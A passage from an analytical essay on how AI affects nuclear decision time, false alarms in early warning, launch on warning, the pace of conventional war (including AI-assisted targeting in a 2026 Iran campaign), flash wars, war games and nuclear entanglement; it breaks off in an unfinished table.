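Ground radars first detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), the American system requires warning from more than one independent source, such as infrared satellites and radar, to keep false alarms rare. But on Blair's timetable, the president hears the options before any radar can confirm the attack.

The president can deliberate until about minute 17. Some advisers may not have joined the call in time, and the others stay silent unless the president asks for their views. The president can order a launch without anyone's agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Staff in the Pentagon's war room then check the president's identity with secret codes and send out an order about half the length of a tweet. Crews authenticate it by minute 22, and missiles leave their silos over the next five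 minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

The time left for the decision is therefore

time to decide = flight time − detection − assessment − conference − transmission and launch

| Step | Minutes on Blair's timetable | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | Hardly |
| Warning teams assess it | 3 | Yes, in part |
| Officials reach the president and advisers | 5 | Hardly |
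| Strategic Command briefs the president | 1 | Perhaps |
| President decides | 7 | – |
| War room verifies and sends the order | 3 | Yes, in part |
| Crews authenticate the order and unlock missiles | 2 | Perhaps, but people do this on purpose |
| Missiles leave their silos | 5 | No |

If the missiles' flight takes 27 minutes and the work before and after the decision takes 10 minutes each, the president has 7 minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) similarly estimates less than 10 minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an advocacy group, allows only 2 minutes for launching silo missiles. That matches Blair's figure for the crews' own work but leaves out the time needed to send the order and launch all the missiles.

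### The minutes AI could save

Several of these steps are physical. A radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, and software won't make rockets leave their silos any faster. The conference mostly depends on finding the president and getting people onto a secure line.

Assessment is the step AI could best speed up, because software can compare a rocket's heat signature with recordings of earlier launches in seconds. But a ballistic missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, and nobody can be sure where it will land until the engines stop, so part of the wait is unavoidable. A gain of two or three minutes for the president seems realistic. Even if AI eliminated assessment time and cut the time needed to send the order to one minute, the president would have 12 minutes to decide instead of 7.

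The value of the time saved also depends on the stage at which it is saved. Faster assessment gives the president longer to think about a warning before radar can confirm it, while sending the order faster adds time at the end, when the evidence is better. If radar confirmation arrives at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to use it, and sending the order two minutes faster would double that. But automation is also most dangerous at the end of the sequence. Hays notes that engineers designed the electronic locks on American warheads to slow the process down and leave room for human checks.

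AI may do more to help leaders use the minutes they have than to give them extra time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, recommends clearer displays, better-trained advisers and earlier recognition that an enemy is preparing to attack. It also warns that bad decisions can result from groupthink, false assumptions and too much information, as well as from haste. AI could easily make the excess of information worse.

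### Missiles that arrive sooner

Other technologies can shorten the flight time itself. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* puts it at 30 minutes for land-based missiles but only 15 for missiles from submarines near the coast. In Blair's reconstruction, the steps other than the decision take 20 minutes in total, five minutes longer than the flight of a submarine's missiles. The United States could not finish the procedure before the first warheads landed unless it skipped steps or ran them at the same time. Those warheads might well be aimed at Washington, and Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time.

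This problem is old. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair dates the launch protocol to the early 1960s and describes it as a response to both kinds of missile. But some newer weapons leave even less warning. Hypersonic glide vehicles fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radars detect them later, though they aren't necessarily faster. Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, even ordinary missiles arrive within minutes.

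Confirming an attack can also become harder. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a system that could approach from the south. Hays thinks this leaves a gap in warning coverage. AI can't analyse data that no sensor has collected, and if it saves three minutes but a missile arrives 15 minutes earlier, leaders still have less time to decide.

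### Launch on warning

The seven-minute limit applies only if the president wants to fire the silo missiles before Russian warheads reach them. The silos' locations are known, and a large attack could destroy most of them. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1968 history in which the US Strategic Air Command favoured firing on warning as the answer to a Soviet submarine strike on the silos.

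Launching on warning lets the defender use its missiles before they are destroyed, but it does not stop the incoming warheads. How much the defender loses by waiting therefore depends on what other forces would survive. American submarines at sea would survive, and on Blair's timetable they begin firing only at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Bombers could also leave their bases early in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a president could therefore delay the response. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that riding out the attack gives a president more time to understand events and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, although any nuclear detonation on American soil would be a catastrophe.

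The value of waiting can be put as a rule. Let *r* be the chance that the warning is real, *S* the loss from waiting if it is real, and *W* the loss from starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Launching makes sense only if

*r* × *S* > (1 − *r*) × *W*

If *W* is 100 and the harm from losing the silo missiles is only 5, because submarines can still retaliate, the president should launch only when more than about 95 per cent sure that the attack is real. If the silos hold the country's entire deterrent and the harm from losing them is 100, anything above 50 per cent is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a state can wait if it is confident that its deterrent would survive.

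That confidence has to cover the command system too, because submarines are no use if nobody is left to give the order or the order can't reach them. Chambers and colleagues say this loss of contact could create pressure to launch early, and they recommend protecting communications as well as weapons.

They nevertheless want to keep the option of a prompt launch. An attacker who knows that the silos might be empty when the warheads arrive has less reason to attack. If they gave up the option, an attacker would know that the silos would be full. Hays explains that the American government deliberately leaves open whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations or after the whole attack.

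The posture has also had critics inside government. An official critique from Jimmy Carter's administration, in the National Security Archive's collection, granted that a president could decide within minutes but objected to a policy that required it. In May 2000, while running for president, George W. Bush called the capability an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", according to the archive. The posture probably adds little deterrence for a country whose submarines can already devastate the attacker, and how much risk it adds depends on how often warnings are wrong and how leaders read them.

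### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live computers, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false and changing counts of incoming missiles. In each case officers checked the sensors directly and found no attack. Hays notes that the 1979 alarm led to the first emergency conference, which assesses the threat, but not to the second, which prepares a response.

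The sensors worked properly in both years. The errors arose in the computers that processed and displayed warning data, so having two kinds of sensor did not prevent them. Having two kinds helped only because people went back to the separate sources. Outgoing orders can also be wrong. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

In September 1983, sunlight and clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely report the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, didn't believe the alarm. According to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested. His superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol.

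Neither of Petrov's reasons came from the satellite data. A program trained only to recognise rocket exhaust could have reported five missiles with high confidence, and would have had no way to assess whether a five-missile attack was plausible. Designers could add a rule that small attacks are implausible, but the rule might not stay true. Petrov expected an American first strike to be massive, whereas an officer today would have to allow for the limited nuclear strikes that American officials openly discuss, so a report of five missiles would be harder to dismiss.

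### What an alarm means in peace and in a crisis

When nuclear attacks are very rare, most alarms can be false even if the warning system is very good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

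Now suppose a severe crisis in which the chance of attack is 1 in 100 each day. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99, and about one false alarm. An alarm now means an attack about 99 per cent of the time. Both results come from Bayes' rule:

chance of attack given an alarm = *a* × *t* / (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

where *a* is the chance of attack that day, *t* the share of attacks that the system detects and *f* the false-alarm rate.

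| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| Peace, with a better detector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 day in 10,000 | 99% |
| Crisis, with confused sensors | 1 in 100 | 1 day in 100 | 50% |

If AI cut false alarms tenfold, from about one every 27 years to one every 270, a peacetime alarm would still be false about 9 times in 10. Most officers would then never see a false alarm in their careers, and might trust the first one they saw far too much.

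Leaders are right to take an alarm more seriously during a war, but they may misjudge how much more likely an attack has become, or assume that the sensors are as reliable as in peacetime. Conventional missiles, jamming and damaged equipment can all cause false alarms. If they raised the false-alarm rate to 1 day in 100, only half of all alarms would be real, but leaders who still relied on the peacetime rate would be 99 per cent sure that an alarm was real. Under the rule for launch on warning, a president with survivable submarines should wait at 50 per cent certainty and launch at 99 per cent.

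Adding an independent second sensor helps far more than somewhat improving the first. If a radar with the same error rates also reported an attack, the peacetime chance that the attack was real would rise from 1 to 99 per cent. This holds only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. AI that merges their data into one assessment could introduce the same fault into both, as the training exercise in NORAD's computers did in 1979.

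Good detectors are also useful when they raise no alarm. In the crisis example, a day without an alarm lowers the chance that an attack is under way from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A government that trusts its sensors can therefore leave its missiles where they are, unless it fears weapons that the sensors can't detect. This is a good argument for using AI in early warning, and it tends to be missing from debates about false alarms.

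### No attacks to learn from

The 99 per cent detection rate in the example can't be measured, because no country has ever detected a nuclear missile attack. There are many recordings of missile tests and space launches, so engineers can train software to recognise a rocket and estimate its path. But Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that judging whether the rocket is part of an attack takes an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack.

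Software trained on simulated attacks learns what its designers think an attack would look like, but a real enemy would probably try to disguise its attack. Messmer adds that nuclear crises are rare and depend heavily on the history of the states involved, so data from other crises may be misleading.

False alarms are easier to count, but still hard to rule out. A system's operators would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that it raises fewer than one every 10,000 days. They can shorten the test by replaying old sensor data, although nearly all of it comes from peacetime.

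Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is less worried. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he argues that combining infrared and radar data with records of past launches would speed up assessment, and that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of today's semi-automated system. This is plausible for recognising rockets, where the records are good. Long also suggests adding intelligence on an enemy's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols. The software would then also be estimating the prior probability of an attack, and it would have almost no examples to learn from.

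### AI in warning systems in 2025–26

Whether early warning already uses AI depends on what counts as AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts as AI the rule-based programs that have long identified missile launches and passed the results to human operators. It also describes Pathfinder, a newer NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, uses a narrower definition and sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

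That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which Mishra and Reiner quote. Cotton said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and spoke of moving toward adopting it in nuclear systems. He also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

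Most of the known projects concern missile tracking in general. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also spot a faulty sensor from its unusual readings, which would help catch the kind of technical failure that caused several past false alarms.

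In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to combine video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence on space and missile threats. The agency wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst, a person supervising the system or an automated process. The score could help a president, but as the Bayes example shows, a score of 99 per cent is meaningful only if someone knows what chance of attack the software started from.

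The sensors are changing at the same time. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era warning constellation and is preparing to field a new one. The new constellation spreads more sensors over several orbits, which makes it harder to destroy. But Hays asks how commanders should weigh lower-quality data from satellites that have not passed the strict certification for nuclear use. Sorting such data is a natural use for AI, but its mistakes would be hard to notice.

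Much less is public about other countries' systems, including Russia's, though a false alarm in Moscow would be as dangerous as one in Washington.

### What happens to the saved time

Hays and Messmer think AI in early warning could give leaders more time. Hays expects that clearer data would allow longer conferences with more people. Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement, probably outweigh the benefits. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, one panellist argued that delay is useful because slow human channels give diplomacy a chance to calm a crisis.

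These views partly concern different situations. Once missiles are in the air, leaders have until they land to decide, and faster analysis leaves more of that time for the decision. In a crisis with no missiles in flight, there is no fixed deadline, so faster analysis just produces a recommendation sooner. Leaders may then feel they have to act on it before the other side acts on its own recommendation.

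Governments can also use the minutes AI saves to adopt a faster launch posture. A state whose warning system was too slow or unreliable for launch on warning might adopt the practice once AI improved the system. It would then have better information but still be more likely to launch by mistake, because previously it would have waited for the first detonation. A country with vulnerable silos might also rely on faster warning instead of paying for more submarines.

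American officials talk mostly about speed, but many of them are talking about missile defence. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* concerns the command system for the planned American missile shield. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, is developing orbital interceptors that could hit missiles while their engines are still burning, which leaves a few minutes at most to act. Firing an interceptor at a false target is far less serious than firing a nuclear missile, so automation is easier to justify in missile defence. It would become a problem for nuclear launch decisions if unchecked alerts from the defence system also reached the president's conference.

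A government could protect the extra time with a rule, such as requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack before any launch order goes out, however early the software finishes. A government with submarines at sea and a secure chain of command would lose little by adopting this rule, but one that expects to lose its capital within 15 minutes would probably refuse.

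## Whether faster conventional war pushes states toward nuclear use

A government that receives a missile warning has only a few minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but one that is losing a conventional war usually has days or weeks. AI could take away much of that time by speeding up the fighting.

### The argument from speed

The argument, which Horowitz summarises before criticising it, has roughly four steps:

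1. AI lets armed forces find and strike targets much faster.
2. The losing side could therefore lose the war, or its leaders, before those leaders have thought properly about nuclear weapons.
3. Leaders who fear this make arrangements in advance. They lower their nuclear threshold, or they authorise subordinates to launch without asking, which is known as pre-delegation.
4. Those arrangements make nuclear war more likely.

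Horowitz also mentions launch on warning as a possible response. He points out that the fear of a fast defeat is enough to change a state's behaviour, whether or not AI could inflict one. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition instead of deliberate reasoning.

The second step combines the fear of quick defeat with the fear of decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces. A government that is losing quickly can still choose between surrender, negotiation and nuclear use, but decapitation may leave nobody able to choose. A state would lower its threshold for nuclear use because it fears defeat, but would pre-delegate launch authority mainly because it fears decapitation.

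In the most extreme version, people lose control of the pace of fighting altogether. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) reports that Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". No war has come close to that, but one recent war gives a good idea of how AI affects the pace.

### Targeting in Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began a joint air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have used them however badly the war went. The campaign can therefore provide evidence about only the first two of the argument's four steps.

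American planners used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and proposes a line of attack and a weapon. Officers could also use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Human officers were supposed to review every target.

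Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command ran the American campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that the head of the air force's special operations command credits AI with getting threat warnings to a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cooper gave a total of more than 5,500 on 11 March, according to DefenseScoop, and the White House counted more than 13,000 over the first 38 days. Those totals give a rough daily pace:

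| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–12 | 4,500 | 410 |
| Days 13–38 | 7,500 | 290 |

Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a slightly higher estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) of 300 to 500 a day after the third week. By either estimate, the pace was highest on the first day, for which planners could prepare targets in advance. It then fell, even though Maven could produce new target lists within minutes.

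Cooper described the early strikes as nearly "double the scale" of the American assault on Iraq in 2003, according to a news report in Jewish World Review. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the change from hours to seconds would suggest. AI removed one bottleneck, but aircraft still have to fly to their targets and ground crews still have to load the next bombs. The first step of the argument is therefore true but easy to exaggerate.

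The pace also left little time for checking. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary American assessment that Klare cites, intelligence maps had not recorded that the building, once part of a military base, was now a school. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, while other reports attribute the strike partly to over-reliance on AI. In either case, the people reviewing a thousand targets in a day missed an old mistake. In a war between nuclear powers, an equally outdated entry could omit that a bunker now serves nuclear forces.

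### Fast strikes and slow defeats

Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, and in July he reportedly told Washington that his forces had nearly run out of designated targets. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

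Faster targeting doesn't necessarily bring faster defeat. A country loses a war when its army collapses, an invader occupies its territory or its government gives in, and software doesn't speed up any of these very much. Iran's leaders, for example, had months to consider their options.

Some wars could be decided much faster, especially at sea, where the outcome may depend largely on a few dozen ships. If China tried to invade Taiwan and lost its landing fleet in two days, its leaders would face a humiliating defeat. But they would still be alive and in command of a nuclear arsenal, with no missile due to land in 15 minutes. Two days is a short time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it is far longer than the seven minutes on Blair's timetable.

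The fear of decapitation has more support. Strikes on the first day of the war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It's unclear how much AI contributed to his killing, since finding one man depends heavily on spies and intercepted calls. Other governments saw how quickly he was killed, but they also saw Iran fight on under his son. An attacker would probably be much more cautious about killing the leader of a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

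### Plans for losing

Horowitz's main reply is that governments already plan for conventional defeat. Scenarios for nuclear use often begin with a conventional war going badly, so planners have allowed for stress and short deadlines. He argues that even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. A country whose army collapses in a week can still have nuclear-armed submarines at sea, and its leaders can still decide afterward whether to use them.

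He makes an exception for countries with entangled command systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. It could cover many cases. More than 2,000 of the targets that American forces struck in Iran, about 15 per cent, were command-and-control sites.

The reply works well against the claim that a fast war would catch governments unprepared, but less well against the claim that speed makes nuclear use more likely, because a government's plan for a conventional defeat may be to fire a nuclear weapon. A faster war reaches that point sooner and leaves less time for anything else to stop the fighting.

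Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state will use a nuclear weapon once its conventional defeat is certain, and that each day of war has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a ceasefire. If defeat takes 30 days, the chance that the war lasts that long is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If defeat takes 5 days, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The ceasefire between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came on the fourth day of fighting.

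This calculation is compatible with Schram's model, in which a short, one-sided war is less likely to end in a nuclear exchange, because that model concerns unintended exchanges. A short war gives those fewer chances to happen, but it also gives diplomats fewer chances to stop the losing side from using nuclear weapons on purpose. The danger of a quick victory therefore depends mostly on what the loser stands to lose. A state would probably accept the loss of a disputed reef, but a regime that expects to fall might use nuclear weapons rather than accept defeat.

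The daily chance of a ceasefire can also change. Leaders who expect defeat within days may negotiate more urgently, and outside powers may intervene sooner, as the United States did in May 2025.

AI may also reduce the need for nuclear weapons on the side it favours. A state that can stop an invasion with conventional missiles has less reason to threaten a nuclear strike. The weaker side has more reason to rely on nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could follow from its perceived conventional inferiority to the United States. An AI lead could therefore make the stronger side less likely to use nuclear weapons and the weaker side more likely to. These effects don't cancel out, because either side can start a nuclear war on its own.

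### Handing out launch authority

The danger of pre-delegation depends on when a commander may launch. If a commander may launch only after nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory and the leadership doesn't answer, the nuclear threshold barely changes. This probably strengthens deterrence, since an attacker can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leader. But if a commander may also launch in response to a conventional attack, a general under bombardment could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

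A state that fears a fast conventional war has a reason to let commanders launch nuclear weapons without waiting for a nuclear attack, because a conventional attack could kill its leadership. This also puts the decision in the hands of more people. If ten commanders each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent.

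Horowitz doubts that many leaders would take this step, because they generally want to keep control over escalation. Autocrats have another reason to refuse. Horowitz notes that they often distrust their own armed forces, and a general who can launch nuclear weapons alone is a dangerous rival. The same distrust could make autocrats more interested in automation.

Governments can also prepare for decapitation more safely by naming successors, keeping leaders in separate places and protecting the communications between them. These measures are cheap compared with a nuclear arsenal, and they don't require anyone to decide in advance when to start a nuclear war. The third step of the argument is therefore weakest for states with secure leaderships and submarines. It is more plausible for a small nuclear power with one capital and a few vulnerable bases. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps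 Pakistan as states that might find automation more tempting.

### When machines react to each other

Fighting could also escalate without any leader feeling rushed, if autonomous weapons on both sides react to each other before people can step in. Suppose a patrol drone switches on its targeting radar near an enemy warship. The ship's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. The drone's software treats jamming as the start of fighting, so the drone fires at the ship. The ship then shoots down the drone and attacks the rest of its group. Both programs have worked as designed, and nobody in either capital has made a decision. The designers could not have tested for this because each side keeps its software secret from the other.

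CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* cites the worry that AI will create such "flash wars". The usual analogy is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to each other's sales. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour.

An exchange like this grows if each reply is stronger than the attack before it. If every reply is *k* times as strong as the previous attack, the *n*th reply is *k*ⁿ times as strong as the first attack. If leaders need six hours to understand what is happening and intervene, machines that reply once an hour will have replied 6 times by then, and machines that reply every ten minutes will have replied 36 times.

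| Strength of each reply | After 6 replies | After 36 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% weaker than the last attack | 0.53 times the original | 0.02 times |
| Equal to the last attack | The same | The same |
| 20% stronger than the last attack | 3 times | 709 times |

Real forces would run out of ammunition long before reaching the bottom-right figure. In the table, speed makes the escalation worse only when each reply is larger than the last. If replies are shrinking, the exchange dies down sooner with faster machines. A government could make replies shrink by having its weapons answer with slightly less force than they receive, though it may fear that an enemy would exploit the restraint.

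The stock-market analogy understates the danger in some ways. During the flash crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. No comparable authority can pause both sides of a war, and losses such as sunk ships can't be reversed. Leaders who agree to a ceasefire also have to get the order to every machine, including any that the enemy is jamming.

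In other ways the analogy overstates the danger. A trading program can sell huge numbers of shares in a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and carries only a few weapons. The trading programs also drove prices down directly through their own trades, whereas drones in a border clash don't control nuclear missiles. The most likely result of a flash war is therefore a severe local battle that leaders learn about afterwards. The nuclear danger comes from how they interpret it, since the accidental sinking of a warship by machines looks just like a deliberate enemy attack.

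Weapons that must act faster than people can are also mostly defensive so far. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, gives missile interceptors and cyber defences as the main examples in its 2020 article on "thinking machines". It says loitering weapons, which circle an area in search of a target, are slow enough for a person to approve each attack. That could change if both sides decide that they lose battles by waiting for approval.

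### RAND's 2020 war game

The American research organisation RAND tried out some of these ideas in a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game set the United States and Japan against China in a future East Asian conflict in which all sides widely used AI and autonomous systems. According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation".

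In the Sasakawa account, the United States first used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, on the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of the blockade, and it failed.

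China then began submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired a large salvo of missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

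It's hard to see from this account how speed caused the escalation. The blockade confused the Americans because a machine had chosen it for reasons they couldn't guess, and a slow machine could have caused the same confusion. The later steps depended more on the players' readiness to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. RAND may have seen effects of speed that the Sasakawa account leaves out, but the sequence it describes is better evidence about misunderstanding than about speed.

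The Americans and Japanese mostly let people make the decisions and sent machines to fight, which RAND considers the least escalatory way to organise forces. China let machines decide much more often while its own people were at risk, which RAND considers the most escalatory. But the more cautious Americans and Japanese also lost the initiative, so a government that wants to win might copy China's arrangement despite the danger.

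All of this comes from one game with one group of players, and different players might have ignored the blockade or stopped after the cargo ship. The game shows a possible path from uncrewed losses to a major battle, but we can't infer from it how often real governments would follow that path.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used a more controlled design, running seven games with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly divided them into teams of three to five, and each team had 30 minutes to advise an American commander. In every game, a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. Four teams learned that it was a drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed aircraft whose crew of four had died.

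None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They suggested diplomatic protests, sanctions threats, fighter escorts and shows of force. One participant said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that had lost a crew proposed strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg doesn't claim statistical proof from it. But the teams that recommended strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance of that match would be 1 in 35.

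The games did not show whether the teams were reacting to the deaths or to the aircraft having people on board. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose a response from a list ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose a weaker response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued or captured.

Two real incidents fit this pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Two incidents can't prove much, but they do show how a government responded to actual losses.

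These findings support the view that uncrewed weapons can slow escalation, at least at its first step. They also suggest that speed has a benefit the argument leaves out. If AI gets warnings to a cockpit within seconds, fewer crews will die, and governments will have fewer deaths to avenge.

The experiments are limited as evidence about nuclear risk. The participants were Americans, nobody played Katunia, and the scenario ended before anyone could respond to the teams' plans. The drone was also under remote human control, so the results concern whether a crew is aboard, not how fast a machine decides. Restraint after a drone loss can also encourage more attacks. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. Similarly, in RAND's game, attacks on uncrewed craft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

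### A missing test of speed

War games are poorly suited to testing speed because they usually proceed in turns. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a game in which China prepares to invade Taiwan and then invades, with only three moves, focused on managing escalation and ending the war. Players in such a game can discuss each move for as long as the organisers allow, however fast the imagined war is. The same applies when AI models play the leaders, as in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), in which two nuclear-armed states avoided war over several turns.

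Lin-Greenberg varied the aircraft and gave every team the same 30 minutes. A researcher could adapt his method to test the argument directly by giving every team the same losing war, but some teams an hour and others several days. The researcher would then count how many teams in each group recommend using a nuclear weapon or delegating the authority to launch one.

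## How a conventional war can threaten nuclear forces unintentionally

A government may turn to nuclear weapons because it is losing a conventional war or, even if it isn't losing, because it believes the enemy has started to destroy its nuclear forces. That belief can easily be wrong, because nuclear and conventional forces share so much equipment.

### Inadvertent escalation and entanglement

The classic account of this danger is Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), a study of the military competition in Europe during the 1980s. It argues that conventional fighting on land, at sea and in the air can create pressure to use nuclear weapons even if nothing malfunctions. For instance, a navy that hunts enemy attack submarines may also threaten the submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

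Inadvertent escalation differs from an accident and from deliberate counterforce in what the attacker intends:

| | Attacker means to hit this target | Attacker means to weaken the nuclear force |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No |
| Inadvertent escalation | Yes | No |
| Deliberate counterforce | Yes | Yes |

The defender can see the damage but has to guess whether it was intended. Some strikes are also hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. For example, if American forces destroy a Chinese nuclear missile because they mistake it for a conventional one, China loses part of its nuclear force to a strike that was aimed at that missile but not meant to hit a nuclear weapon.

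A conventional war is more likely to threaten nuclear forces unintentionally when they share equipment or bases with conventional forces, which is called entanglement. A single version of China's DF-26 missile, for example, can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) also apply the term to conventional weapons that can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces, even if those forces share nothing with conventional ones.

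Governments have reasons to leave their nuclear and conventional forces entangled. One satellite that serves both costs less than two, and *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) notes that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups. China may also benefit from the ambiguity, since an enemy afraid of hitting a nuclear missile may not attack the conventional ones.

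### A radar strike seen from both sides

Suppose the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war, and Russia begins attacking American satellites. Russia's early-warning radars detect incoming nuclear missiles, but they also track objects in space, so they could help aim the anti-satellite weapons. The United States destroys one of these radars with cruise missiles. American planners see the strike as a way to protect satellites, unrelated to nuclear war. They may even consider it restrained, because it kills few people and leaves Russia's missiles alone.

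Russia now has a gap in its warning coverage. Nuclear missiles could arrive through it with less warning, and if a satellite detects a launch from that direction, no radar can confirm it. Russian leaders have to decide whether the Americans were protecting their own satellites or preparing for a first strike.

The answer depends on how likely the Americans were to hit the radar for conventional reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moscow had put the chance of an imminent American nuclear attack at 2 per cent. If the Americans were planning one, they would hit the radar 90 per cent of the time. If they weren't, they would hit it with probability *c*. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a nuclear attack after the strike is

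0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + *c* × 0.98)

| What Moscow thinks the radar means to the Americans | *c* | Chance that a nuclear attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
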